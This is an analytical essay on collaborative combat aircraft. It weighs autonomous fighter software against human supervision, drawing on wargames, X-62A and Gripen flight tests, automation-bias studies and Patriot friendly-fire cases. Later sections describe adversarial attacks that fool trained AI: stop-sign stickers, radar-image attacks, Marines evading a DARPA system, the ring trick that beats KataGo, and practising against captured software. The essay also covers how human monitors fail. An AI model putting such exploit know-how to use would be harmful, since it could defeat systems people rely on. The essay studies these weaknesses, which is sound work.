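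The first wave was the closest the game came to an uncrewed force. The CCAs would search for targets ahead of the fighters, and human controllers would review their sensor data before clearing them to attack. Gunzinger and colleagues call this "human-on-the-loop", but if a CCA needs clearance to attack, a human is in the loop for that attack. Relay drones would connect the CCAs to E-7s outside the most dangerous airspace.

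All three plans used crewed fighters at some point in the campaign. The game was meant to explore how CCAs could work with crewed aircraft, so it never compared a mixed force with an uncrewed one. The participants, who were experienced, agreed unanimously that CCAs would not reduce the number of modern fighters the Air Force needs, but the game didn't test this judgement.

They also thought CCAs should do more than accompany fighters. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wargames Show CCA Could Have Huge Influence in a Pacific War* says they wanted CCAs to be "additive" to crewed aircraft, not just "tethered" to them.

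Crewed aircraft also had a role from the start in a 2024 exercise with more than 60 participants and eleven imaginary CCA designs, because the teams had to support strikes by bombers and fighters. One team used supersonic, fighter-like CCAs as a screen in front of crewed F-15EXs. In 2023 every team had rejected such expensive designs, reasoning that the Air Force might as well buy more F-35s.

Some of the people involved had an interest in the results. The Mitchell Institute is part of the Air & Space Forces Association, and its reports call for a larger Air Force budget. Executives from the drone makers Kratos and General Atomics spoke at the launch of the 2023 game's findings, according to the Mitchell Institute's *Research Report Release* (2024). Two of the three team leaders in 2024 appear to have been these executives. A recommendation to buy many CCAs and more crewed fighters suits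 both the institute and the manufacturers, although it could still be correct.

Gunzinger argues that without crewed fighters, CCAs would lose much of their cost advantage, because the Air Force would have to put the fighters' advanced equipment in them. How much this matters depends on how many of the CCAs need that equipment. One line of attack in the 2023 game had eight F-35s and 16 CCAs. If an F-35A costs $83 million and a CCA $28 million, replacing the eight fighters with CCAs for the same money would add about 24, for a total of 40. Each CCA in that attack carried six missiles, as many as an F-35, so the uncrewed team would have 240 missiles instead of 144. But it would lose the F-35s' sensors and the eight pilots. If eight people elsewhere took over from the pilots, each would have to direct five jets instead of two, over longer links that the enemy was trying to jam.

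## How well autonomous aircraft fight without a person

An uncrewed team may carry more missiles than a mixed one for the same money, but the extra missiles help only if the software uses them well. Similarly, the delay from human approval weakens the team only if the jets would have done better without the pilot.

Suppose a team of CCAs fights the same battle 100 times with a lead pilot approving its shots and 100 times alone. If it wins 50 battles with the pilot and 60 alone, requiring approval has lost it ten battles. If it wins only 40 alone, the pilot has added ten wins, even with the delay of waiting for approval. The best-known flight tests instead match software against a human pilot or check whether it can do one part of the job.

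Beating a human pilot suggests that software should do the flying, as it already does in a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), but it doesn't show that the software can do without a human supervisor.

### Five wins in a simulator

In August 2020 DARPA held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. A program from Heron Systems, a small American company, fought an experienced F-16 pilot five times in a simulator and won every time. If the two had been equally good, the program would have had a 1-in-32 chance of winning all five.

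Aerospace America, a magazine for engineers, attributes the wins partly to superhuman aim, since the program could land cannon shots from angles that seemed impossible. The program also had far more information than the pilot. Browne and colleagues point out that it had perfect information about the simulated world, including the opponent's position, speed and direction at every moment.

The trials are therefore good evidence that software can turn and aim better than a pilot when it is given the location of everything around it, but they didn't test whether it could find those locations itself.

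### How a program learns to dogfight

Heron's program learned through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things in a simulation and gets points for good results. Each training fight repeats four steps many times:

1. The simulator gives the program the situation, such as the position and speed of both aircraft.
2. The program chooses how to move the controls.
3. The simulator calculates where both aircraft go next.
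4. The program receives a reward, such as points for getting behind the opponent or a penalty for hitting the ground.

The aim is to get the highest total reward, with later rewards counting for less than immediate ones:

*Total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …*

Here r₁ is the reward for the first move, r₂ the reward for the second, and so on. The designers choose γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a hard turn loses one point now because it slows the aircraft, but leads to a shot worth ten points five moves later. If γ is 0.9, the shot adds 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9 points, so the turn is worth making. If γ is 0.5, the shot adds only about 0.3 points, so the turn isn't worth making. Training adjusts the program to make choices with high totals more likely.

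In self-play, a program trains against copies of itself. Its opponents improve as it does, and nobody has to supply examples of good flying. But the program practises mostly against the tactics its copies use.

The program also learns only the behavior that earns points in training. A pilot might refuse a head-on gun attack for fear of a collision, but the program will avoid one only if training deducts enough points for collisions.

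### From the simulator to a real F-16

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that software can fly it. According to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, AI programs flew it in 12 tests in December 2022.

The AI next flew a dogfight against a crewed F-16. Defense One's *AI-powered F-16 impresses ride-along SECAF in dogfight* dates the first one to September 2023 and reports that officials wouldn't say who won. *Does a Fighter Pilot Have to Be Human?* (Strauss, 2024) dates it to April 2024, which is when the military announced it. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, and safety pilots aboard could switch the AI off.

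In December 2023, Frank Kendall warned that a force with a human in the loop would lose. On 2 May 2024, he flew in the X-62A for an hour. At one point the X-62A and a crewed F-16 chased each other in a circle, each trying to get into position to launch a missile. Kendall called the contest roughly even. He said the F-16's pilot was very good, with 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience, and that a less experienced pilot would have lost.

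The software did less than the Air Force first claimed. A press release said neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls during the entire flight. Browne and colleagues found that the AI flew only parts of these tests. It couldn't take off, fly to the test area, set up the dogfight, end it safely or land. It also needed the opposing aircraft to constantly send it accurate information, which no enemy would do. The Air Force corrected the press release after the officers asked about the claim.

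The change from five wins to an even fight doesn't show that autonomous aircraft got worse, because the software, the pilot and the aircraft had all changed, and one flight isn't enough to rank a program against a pilot. The X-62A's main achievement was showing that software trained in simulation could fly a fighter close to another aircraft without crashing.

### Flying with real sensors

In April 2026, an AI program used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A towards a T-38, a small training jet. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that previous tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data.

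Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) counts 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights but doesn't give the number of failed attempts. To complete an intercept, the aircraft, an X-62A, had to reach a good tactical position but didn't have to shoot anything down.

Testing with simulated sensor data is legitimate. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that real data is ambiguous, incomplete and noisy, so engineers often replace it with simulated data to test one problem at a time. But solving each problem separately doesn't show that the software can handle them together. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, the Air Force's account of the April flights, doesn't mention jamming, decoys or other aircraft that the software could have confused with the T-38.

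European companies have tested software at longer range. Saab (2025), the Swedish maker of the Gripen fighter, reports three flights in which an AI program called Centaur took control of a Gripen E. The program manoeuvred the aircraft against an opponent beyond visual range and signalled to the pilot when to fire. Helsing (2025), the German company that makes Centaur, says it uses self-play reinforcement learning.

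These flights also came closer to real conditions. Centaur used data from the aircraft's own sensors, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter*. GovConExec's *Saab Tests Helsing’s AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet* reports that Saab changed the mission parameters and withheld essential data to see how the program performed.

Accounts differ on how much Centaur flew. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* reports that the first two tests used a simulator and that a pilot followed Centaur's commands in the third. If so, the real flight tested Centaur's tactics more than its ability to fly the aircraft. Tactics are the harder part at this range because they involve deciding when to approach, shoot and turn away. But three tests don't show whether Centaur's tactics are better than a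 good pilot's.

In November 2026 Saab announced similar trials with its own AI program, which it had also trained in simulation. Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems* reports that the company expects operational testing or use within months. This is the manufacturer's own forecast, and testing alone would fulfil it.

### Who decided what

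People made some of the important decisions in all these flights, and in the recent missile tests:

| Test | What the software decided | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| X-62A dogfights, 2023–24 | How to manoeuvre during parts of the flight | When to switch the software on and off |
| Centaur on a Gripen E, 2025 | What manoeuvres to make and when to recommend a shot | Whether to act on the recommendation or take back control |
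| MQ-28 missile shot, December 2025 | How to fly between commands | When to take off, patrol, attack and fire |
| X-62A intercepts, April 2026 | How to reach a good position against the T-38 | That the T-38 was the target |
| YFQ-44A missile shot, July 2026 | How to intercept the target and carry out the launch | Whether to fire |
| Saab's own program, announced November 2026 | How to fly the Gripen E beyond visual range | The scenario and the objectives |
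| YFQ-42A missile shot, November 2026 | How to carry out the operator's commands | Whether to fire, under the programme's rules |

The two American missile shots tested the least. Both the July and November targets were digital (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). In July the missile itself was also inert, according to an Air Force spokesperson quoted in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026), although New Atlas had called it live.

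The Australian MQ-28 destroyed a real target drone. A crewed F/A-18F Super Hornet found and tracked the target, and an operator aboard an E-7 radar aircraft authorised the shot. Colin Miller, a Boeing executive, said the operator gave only four main commands: to take off, patrol, commit to the interception, and arm and fire.

The whole engagement took four commands, which is some evidence that one person could direct several jets. But there was only one target, and a crewed fighter had already identified it.

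The flights are good evidence that people can leave more of the flying to software, but not that they should let it approve shots, because nobody let the software decide to fire a missile.

### Three reasons for doubt

The most detailed case against trusting the software comes from Browne and colleagues, who include test pilots with experience of drones and stealth fighters. Their argument has three steps:

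1. Software often misunderstands what its sensors detect, and air combat is full of confusing information.
2. Software copes badly with situations that differ from its training, and nobody can gather complete training data for a war before it starts.
3. Opponents can find tricks that make the software fail, sometimes very simple ones.

These weaknesses reinforce one another. A program with poor training data misreads more situations, which gives an enemy more ways to fool it.

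A pilot's displays may show friendly aircraft as enemies, show aircraft that don't exist, or omit real ones. Browne and colleagues argue that experienced pilots can recognise when information is unreliable, look for more and change their plans. They say AI programs have avoided this problem by getting perfect information in tests.

The 2026 intercepts weaken that last point, because the X-62A used a real sensor to follow a real aircraft. They do little to address the point about confusing information, since following one known T-38 is far easier than working out which of several aircraft is hostile.

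The article's discussion of self-driving cars, one of its main examples, is partly out of date. Browne and colleagues say that Waymo and Cruise had yet to deploy fully autonomous vehicles successfully. Waymo has carried paying passengers without a human driver since 2020, first around Phoenix and then in other American cities, and by 2025 it was providing hundreds of thousands of trips a week. Their account fits Cruise better, because General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

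Waymo's success shows that years of work can overcome some failures of perception, but it is weaker evidence about combat. Waymo's cars drive in areas the company has mapped, collect new data on every trip and can usually stop when something confuses them, and other drivers aren't trying to make them crash.

American pilots' last two documented shootdowns of crewed fighters were in 1999 and 2017, so there are few recent real fights to train autonomous aircraft on. Browne and colleagues add that simulations contain only what their designers know about. They cite software for detecting breast cancer whose accuracy fell from 93% to 70% when researchers tried it on the same task at a different hospital.

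Reinforcement learning creates its own practice fights, so the shortage of real ones is less serious than it sounds. The AlphaDogfight winner found shots that surprised experienced pilots, so Browne and colleagues go too far when they say the most advanced algorithms can only regurgitate their training data in complex ways.

But a simulator can be wrong about the enemy. If its designers think an enemy missile reaches 80 nautical miles and it reaches 110, the program may learn to fly as if it were out of range at distances where the missile can hit it. Randomly varying the missile's range in training would help if the designers varied it widely enough, but it wouldn't help with a weapon or tactic that nobody imagined.

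Human pilots face the same surprise, and most of them have never shot down a fighter either. But they can often learn from a single radio warning, such as "their missiles reach farther than we thought". Software may need new training and testing first, although every jet can then receive the improvement at once. People probably have the advantage in the first few days of a war, but whether they or the software would adapt faster over a long one is an open question.

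Software that recognizes objects can be deceived. Stickers on a stop sign made an image-recognition program classify it as a speed limit sign with over 90% confidence. Another attack caused software to misidentify military vehicles in radar images up to 64% of the time, and the attackers didn't need to know how the software worked. US Marines got past a DARPA surveillance system by hiding under a cardboard box, holding branches in front of themselves or doing somersaults.

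None of these systems had to identify aircraft in flight. A pattern that fools a program looking at a still image may stop working when the aircraft turns, or when a second sensor gives a different result. The examples show that the weakness is common in trained software, but not how often it would make a CCA fail.

Browne and colleagues sometimes call the three problems nearly insurmountable and sometimes say they make autonomy unrealistic in the near term. Their evidence better supports the second claim. Byrnes's earlier case for pilotless fighters doesn't entirely contradict it, because "Nightfall" is about a future aircraft and the newer article assesses existing software.

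In early 2023, Air Force leaders wanted CCAs that could operate untethered, but by September 2024 Kendall said the aircraft needed tight control and would return to base by default if they lost contact. Browne and colleagues see this as a retreat that doesn't fix the software's weaknesses and leaves busy pilots to monitor unreliable aircraft.

One recommendation is to buy only enough early CCAs for experiments until tests show the software works against realistic opponents. The Air Force instead ordered two designs into production about a year later. That decision shows confidence, or perhaps urgency, but it isn't evidence that the software works against such opponents.

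### How to beat a champion Go program

The clearest example of extremely good software losing to a simple trick comes from the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of their opponent's stones by surrounding it. Programs have beaten the best human players since 2016. One of the strongest, KataGo, learned mainly by playing against itself.

The researcher Tony Wang and his colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it plays normal Go so badly that amateurs can beat it. Its best-known trick is to let KataGo build a large ring of stones and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring, while a decent human player would see it coming.

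The 97% record was the attacking program's, although Browne and colleagues attribute it to amateur players. A strong amateur did later learn the trick and beat KataGo repeatedly without a computer's help during the games.

KataGo probably has this weakness because it trained against copies of itself that rarely played the ring trick, so it got little practice defending against it. Winning millions of those games didn't reveal the problem, and winning many simulated dogfights wouldn't reveal a similar weakness in an autonomous aircraft.

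In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences against the ring trick: training the program on examples of it, training the program repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some stopped the attacks that were already known, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new versions of the trick.

An enemy would find it harder to exploit a CCA this way, because Wang's program could play KataGo as many times as needed, while an air force risks losing aircraft each time it tries a new tactic in battle. Noise and unexpected movements might also spoil a tactic that works in simulation.

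An enemy that steals the jet's software or recovers it from a wreck can practise against it in a simulator instead of in battle. The US Air Force expects to lose some of its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, so the enemy may have wrecks to examine. An approximate copy of the software might be enough, since the trick that beat the Go program KataGo also worked against other Go programs.

A trick that works against one autonomous jet would probably work against 500 jets with the same software, whereas two pilots with different experience may not both fall for it. The Air Force could correct all 500 jets at once if it found out why they were failing and its fix also worked against new versions of the trick.

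### What a supervising pilot would notice

A person watching an opponent use the ring trick against KataGo could easily prevent the loss. They would see the same board, have time between moves and recognise a danger that the program does not detect.

A lead pilot has a harder job because the cockpit display shows what the jets' software has concluded. If the software mistakes a decoy for a fighter, the pilot may see a fighter too. Browne and colleagues warn that AI systems under attack often report high confidence in wrong answers. That confidence removes one of the few clues that would make a busy pilot check.

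A fatal Tesla crash in 2019 illustrates both bad machine perception and the limits of human supervision. The car's Autopilot failed to detect a lorry across the road and never braked or steered, although the lorry had been visible to the human eye for five seconds. Autopilot relied on the driver to watch the road and take over, but the driver did not do so in time.

The driver had only one car to watch. If a lead pilot watches four CCAs in turn for ten seconds each, each jet goes unwatched for 30 seconds at a time. In a dogfight, a jet turning at 24 degrees a second could complete two full circles in that time. At dogfighting range, a supervisor would usually discover a failure from its result.

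Supervision is more likely to work at longer range. If the software mistakes a decoy for a fighter at 40 nautical miles, the pilot in the earlier example has 54 seconds before the jet can fire effectively. That is enough time to check the target with the crewed fighter's own radar, if the pilot has a reason to check this target and not the others. A second CCA would be a weaker check, because its software might make the same mistake.

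Software can also enforce some limits without a person noticing a problem first. Alongside the April 2026 intercepts, the Air Force tested stronger safety rules on the X-62A to stop AI programs from exceeding limits that operators set. A rule like this could keep a jet out of an airline route even if an enemy had completely fooled its software, but it wouldn't stop the jet from attacking the wrong aircraft inside its permitted area.

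## When human checks correct the machine and when they add errors

Safety rules can keep a jet inside its permitted area, but something still has to decide which aircraft in that area to attack. A lead pilot who must approve each attack will stop some mistaken ones, but will also reject some correct ones and miss the chance to make others by taking too long.

### When approval pays

A simple model compares these effects. It uses six quantities:

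- *e* is the share of proposed attacks that are wrong.
- *c* is the share of those wrong attacks that the person stops.
- *v* is the share of right attacks that the person wrongly vetoes.
- *d* is the share of the remaining right attacks that the team loses through delay.
- *H* is the harm of a wrong attack.
- *B* is the benefit of a right one.

Approval pays when the harm it prevents is greater than the benefit it gives up:

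*e·c·H > (1 − e)·(v + (1 − v)·d)·B*

Suppose the jets propose 1,000 attacks and 5% of them are wrong. The pilot stops 60% of the wrong ones, vetoes 2% of the right ones, and loses 8% of the remaining right ones through delay. With these invented numbers, the pilot stops 30 of the 50 wrong attacks but also loses about 93 of the 950 right ones. Requiring the pilot's approval does more good than harm if a wrong attack does more than about 3.1 times as much harm as a right one does good.

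If the pilot catches only 10% of the wrong attacks, requiring approval still prevents 93 right attacks but only five wrong ones. For the requirement to be justified, a wrong attack would have to do about 18.7 times as much harm as a right one does good.

| Change to the first example | H must be greater than |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1 B |
| The pilot catches 10% of wrong attacks | 18.7 B |
| Approval arrives early enough that delay loses nothing | 0.6 B |
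| Delay loses 70% of the remaining right attacks, as it might in a dogfight | 22.4 B |
| Only 1% of proposed attacks are wrong | 16.2 B |

The harm also depends on what the jet would hit. Firing a missile at a decoy wastes it, but that is probably less than three times as bad as shooting down an enemy fighter is good. Firing one at an airliner is far worse. Some people would refuse to weigh an airliner against any number of enemy fighters, and the formula can't settle whether they should.

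The pilot must also be able to tell wrong attacks from right ones. A pilot who rejected half of all requests at random would stop half the wrong attacks, but *H* would have to exceed about 20.5 *B* to make up for the right attacks lost.

### Teams of people and AI compared with either alone

Most of the evidence on how well people check software comes from civilian work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI performed separately and together.

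The tasks varied, so the researchers converted every result to the same scale, Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. On average, people and AI working together did slightly worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, with a plausible range of −0.39 to −0.07). The combination still did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64).

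The average combines two opposite results. A person and an AI working together did better than either alone when the person was the better of the two (0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

One set of experiments shows the difference by using the same design for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to ignore the AI. If so, a pilot who is bad at identifying aircraft will also be bad at choosing which of the software's identifications to reject.

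Newer studies don't all agree on the average effect. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper about overseeing AI, notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss when it included only studies from 2022 and 2023. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found a loss again, this time in experiments with generative AI. The combination did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone, with a *g* of −0.35 based on 171 results. The exact figure should be treated with some caution, because AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

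These averages apply only loosely to CCAs. In the 2024 collection, a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, much as a lead pilot does when approving a shot. But the experiments didn't put people in a fighter while an enemy tried to deceive them and the software. It is also unclear which of the two opposite results fits a CCA team, because software may be better at aiming and turning while a pilot may be better at noticing that a supposed enemy is behaving like an airliner.

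The measure of success matters even more. Many of the experiments measured overall accuracy, which treats all errors alike. In the first example above, the jets alone would be right in 950 of 1,000 cases. With the pilot, the team would make about 857 right attacks and stop 30 wrong ones, for only 887 good outcomes. Judged by accuracy, the pilot makes the team worse. But if a wrong attack does five times as much harm as a right one does good, the team with the pilot does more net good, by about 757 to 700 in units of *B*. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about medicine and bail decisions, where it can be worth including a person who prevents rare but very harmful errors.

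Teams in the 2026 analysis also did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which suggests dividing the work instead of having a person repeat it. This result was exploratory, so something else about those experiments could explain it. A CCA team already divides the work when software flies and a pilot chooses targets. But if the pilot checks the same data the software used to identify a target, the pilot is repeating the software's job and may add little except delay.

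### How often people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. A pilot with this bias would have a low *c*, because he or she would let wrong attacks through.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the job of approving a shot. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had also attended university. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail.

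After answering, participants usually received advice that they believed came from either an AI or a human analyst. They could then keep or change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was correct, and told participants that the adviser either had been tested extensively or was still being tested.

When the AI's advice was wrong on the easier questions, cadets changed to the wrong answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases, compared with 18.2% for the public. These estimates adjust for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI. Cadets sensibly changed their answers almost twice as often when they heard that the adviser was well tested. Hearing this made little difference to how often the public changed theirs.

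Cadets did not catch all of the other 91.7% of errors. Some had already made the same mistake as the AI, so they had no reason to change their answer. In practice rounds without time pressure, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than guessing. If both groups were as accurate in the real rounds as in practice, cadets would have ended up with the right answer in about 69% of the cases where the AI was wrong, and the public in about 34%. These are rough estimates of *c*, and probably too high because the real rounds were harder. They still show that skill at identifying aircraft matters at least as much as resistance to bad advice.

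Kahn and colleagues also say that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time. That figure can't serve as an estimate of *v*, because it seems to include people who agreed with the advice from the start and so had nothing to change.

The researchers think West Point's training may explain the cadets' better results, but they acknowledge the experiment can't prove this. The two groups also took the test three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The test involved no flying, and the cadets received a few bonus points in a course for taking part.

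*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a much more worrying result. Students and members of the public played drone operators. They saw eight images of places for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking each place as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether the place was enemy or civilian.

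A robot then gave a randomly chosen opinion. Although it had told participants that it could make mistakes, they changed their answer in 58.3% of the cases where it contradicted them in the first experiment (135 participants) and in 67.3% in the second (423 participants). In those cases, their accuracy fell from about 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second. A plain machine that showed its answer in a text box changed people's minds nearly as often as a humanlike one that talked and gestured.

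The 8% and 58% figures differ partly because the two studies count different things, but the tasks also differed. In the easier rounds of the West Point experiment, people could check the advice by comparing the aircraft with a guide. In the drone experiment, the symbol had disappeared, so people could check the robot's answer only against their fleeting memory of the symbol. Those who deferred to the robot had been less confident to begin with. A lead pilot whose display shows only the output of the jets' software is in a similar position to the people in the drone experiment.

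Experience with the task also seems to help. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies but not in four others. The four all used experts doing work that matched their jobs, while five of the nine used online workers, who had little reason to care whether they were right. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, several participants doubted that a robot adviser could understand morality, and none described following it blindly. But people don't always notice when advice has influenced them, so their accounts are weaker evidence than a count of changed answers.

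The danger may also grow as the software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review finding that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. If better software cuts wrong proposals from 5% to 1% and the pilot's catch rate drops from 60% to 10%, *H* has to exceed about 97 *B*, so approval would be hard to justify unless a mistake would be catastrophic.

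### Watching a screen without knowing what is happening

People can also miss errors because they have lost track of events. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues put 28 non-pilots in a simulator with an automated pilot. The participants had to find and classify armed ships hidden among fishing boats and cargo vessels. One version of the automated pilot followed a fixed route, and the person had to steer it away from enemy ships. The other avoided the ships' weapons by itself.

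The second version reduced damage to the aircraft, especially when there were many ships, and made results more consistent. But with many ships, 44.4% of participants correctly answered a question about the situation afterwards, down from 70.3% with the simpler version. The two versions came with different questions, one about how many ships of a certain colour had appeared and the other about which area had the fewest ships, so some of the drop could be because the second version's question was harder.

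When too many ships were close together, the automated pilot sometimes couldn't find a safe path. It flew on towards the enemy without warning, and some participants didn't take over in time. Eye trackers showed that people looked at the control station as much with the more capable version of the automated pilot as with the less capable one. An air force therefore can't confirm that pilots are supervising their CCAs properly just by checking that they are looking at the display.

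### Friendly aircraft shot down by Patriot missiles

The clearest military example of people failing to stop a machine's mistake is from the 2003 invasion of Iraq and involves Patriot, an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies what the radar detects, and a crew has to decide quickly whether the computer is right.

On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A British military inquiry later reconstructed what happened:

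1. The Patriot computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The criteria were broad because they had to cover many such missiles from around the world.
2. The system sent a signal asking the aircraft to identify itself as friendly and received no answer. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed without the airmen knowing.
3. The crew had little other information. Their battery's own communications equipment hadn't arrived, so they relied on another battery nearby for contact with headquarters.
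4. They believed a missile was coming at them and had about a minute to decide. They fired, and both men in the Tornado died.

The inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had focused on recognising general types of threat rather than spotting false alarms. The inquiry also thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, which would have saved two lives.

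The next day, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar was targeting him and fired at it. The radar belonged to a Patriot battery, and nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the system misidentified the plane as a ballistic missile.

In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised the equipment used to identify friendly aircraft and the poor sharing of information between units. It also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than the Iraq war, in which Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board called for more operator involvement, along with new software, displays and training to make that possible.

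A crew was already making the decision to fire, so adding a person would not have saved the Tornado. The crew's *c* was low for this kind of error because the computer's classification, the missing reply and their training all favored firing. But we can't tell from the shootings how often Patriot crews were wrong overall, since a false alarm that a crew correctly ignores doesn't lead to an inquiry.

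A crew can also introduce an error that the machine hasn't made. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. The US Navy's inquiry described the system's role more narrowly, finding that Aegis data showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. In both accounts, the system gave the crew correct information that they didn't use.

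### Behaviour that is unexpected but correct

Stopping a correct action is also an error, and autonomous jets give people a new reason to make it by acting in ways they don't expect. Major Greg Search, the first US Air Force pilot to operate a CCA (the YFQ-42A), writes in *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026) that the hardest part of testing was behaviour that is "both correct and unexpected". Test pilots learn to stop when a machine does something surprising, but an autonomous jet is valuable partly because it can find solutions its operator hasn't thought of.

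On the first live flight with the new software, the jet had to hold a given height and speed and stay inside an area on a map, but it could choose which way to turn. When it made a turn Search considered inappropriate, he ordered it onto a heading the team had already planned, because an unexpected turn could have led to a mid-air collision. This was sensible in a test, where stopping does little harm and experts can work out afterwards what happened. In combat, a pilot who did the same might undo a good manoeuvre.

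In another of his examples, one corner of a patrol area becomes unavailable. A human pilot would probably follow the new boundary. The autonomous jet might cut across to cover more ground, which could look like a fault even if it works better. Search says the Air Force has no guidance that teaches operators to tell unexpected but useful behavior from a malfunction. He fears they will reject any behavior they don't understand.

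He proposes an "agent manual" for supervising autonomous aircraft of every type, built on three ideas:

Sorting tasks by how hard they are for the software helps a pilot decide which jet to watch. An oddly shaped area may make no difference to a person but confuse software trained only on rectangles. A pilot who judges the risk by how hard the task would be for a person would then watch the wrong jet.

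Operators could use probabilities instead of intuition if simulators mapped how reliably the software does each task under different conditions. They would also have to know how closely the training resembles the present mission, including the quality of the sensor data.

Ratings of a task's difficulty should account for how much attention the operator can give. A fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy might manage to give an autonomous jet one instruction every five minutes. A task that needs more frequent instructions should count as harder for the jet, even if it could do the task easily with a ground operator who has time to help.

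The first and third ideas seem right, and they fit the evidence on fan-out. Probabilities are harder to get, because a simulator leaves out whatever its designers didn't foresee. Search recognises this problem and says operators should judge whether the training conditions hold in combat. That is a difficult judgement for the busy pilot the manual is supposed to help.

How much surprise a pilot should tolerate also depends on the action. A strange turn in empty airspace can do little harm, so a pilot who overrides it probably raises *v* for no good reason, but a strange choice of target could kill someone. Search expects future jets to control everything from engine start to landing except target selection and weapon use. His argument is therefore mainly about letting the jets fly in unexpected ways, and gives little reason to approve a shot the pilot doesn't understand.

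### Centaurs and minotaurs

The American defence analyst Paul Scharre calls a team of machines led by people a "centaur". Machines react fast, handle a lot of data and strike precisely, while people cope better with unexpected situations and moral choices. He therefore expects the two together to outperform either alone in most cases, though he accepts that fully autonomous weapons may have some role.

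In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) expect that in many teams AI will give the orders and people will carry them out. They call such a team a minotaur, after the creature with a bull's head on a human body. They argue that AI is improving at mental work faster than robots are at moving through mud or handling objects. Software already tells Amazon's warehouse workers what to collect and where to find it. An army could similarly let software choose targets while soldiers load and move the guns.

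This argument is weaker for aircraft, as Sparrow and Henschke partly concede. Aircraft don't have to climb stairs or pick things up, so an air force doesn't need a human in the formation to do physical work. People would still load and repair the jets on the ground, but that is no reason to put a machine in command of a pilot.

Their other argument applies to pilots too. If an AI is usually right, people will stop contradicting it and gradually come to treat its advice as orders. A lead pilot could become part of a minotaur this way without anyone deciding it. For example, the software is leading the team if it ranks the targets, recommends which to attack and tells the pilot where to fly so that the fighter's radar can help, and the pilot agrees every time.

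Scharre's model centaur is C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells with a rapid-fire gun. It could work by itself, but a person has to authorise each engagement to protect friendly aircraft. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that it is a minotaur because the operator is unlikely to refuse. Measuring how often operators stop the system when it is wrong would show which view is right.

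In the West Point study, cadets usually kept their own answer when the AI misled them, which suggests that people don't inevitably defer to it. But they answered only ten questions and knew it was a test. Someone who has seen the software be right 500 times might defer to it more.

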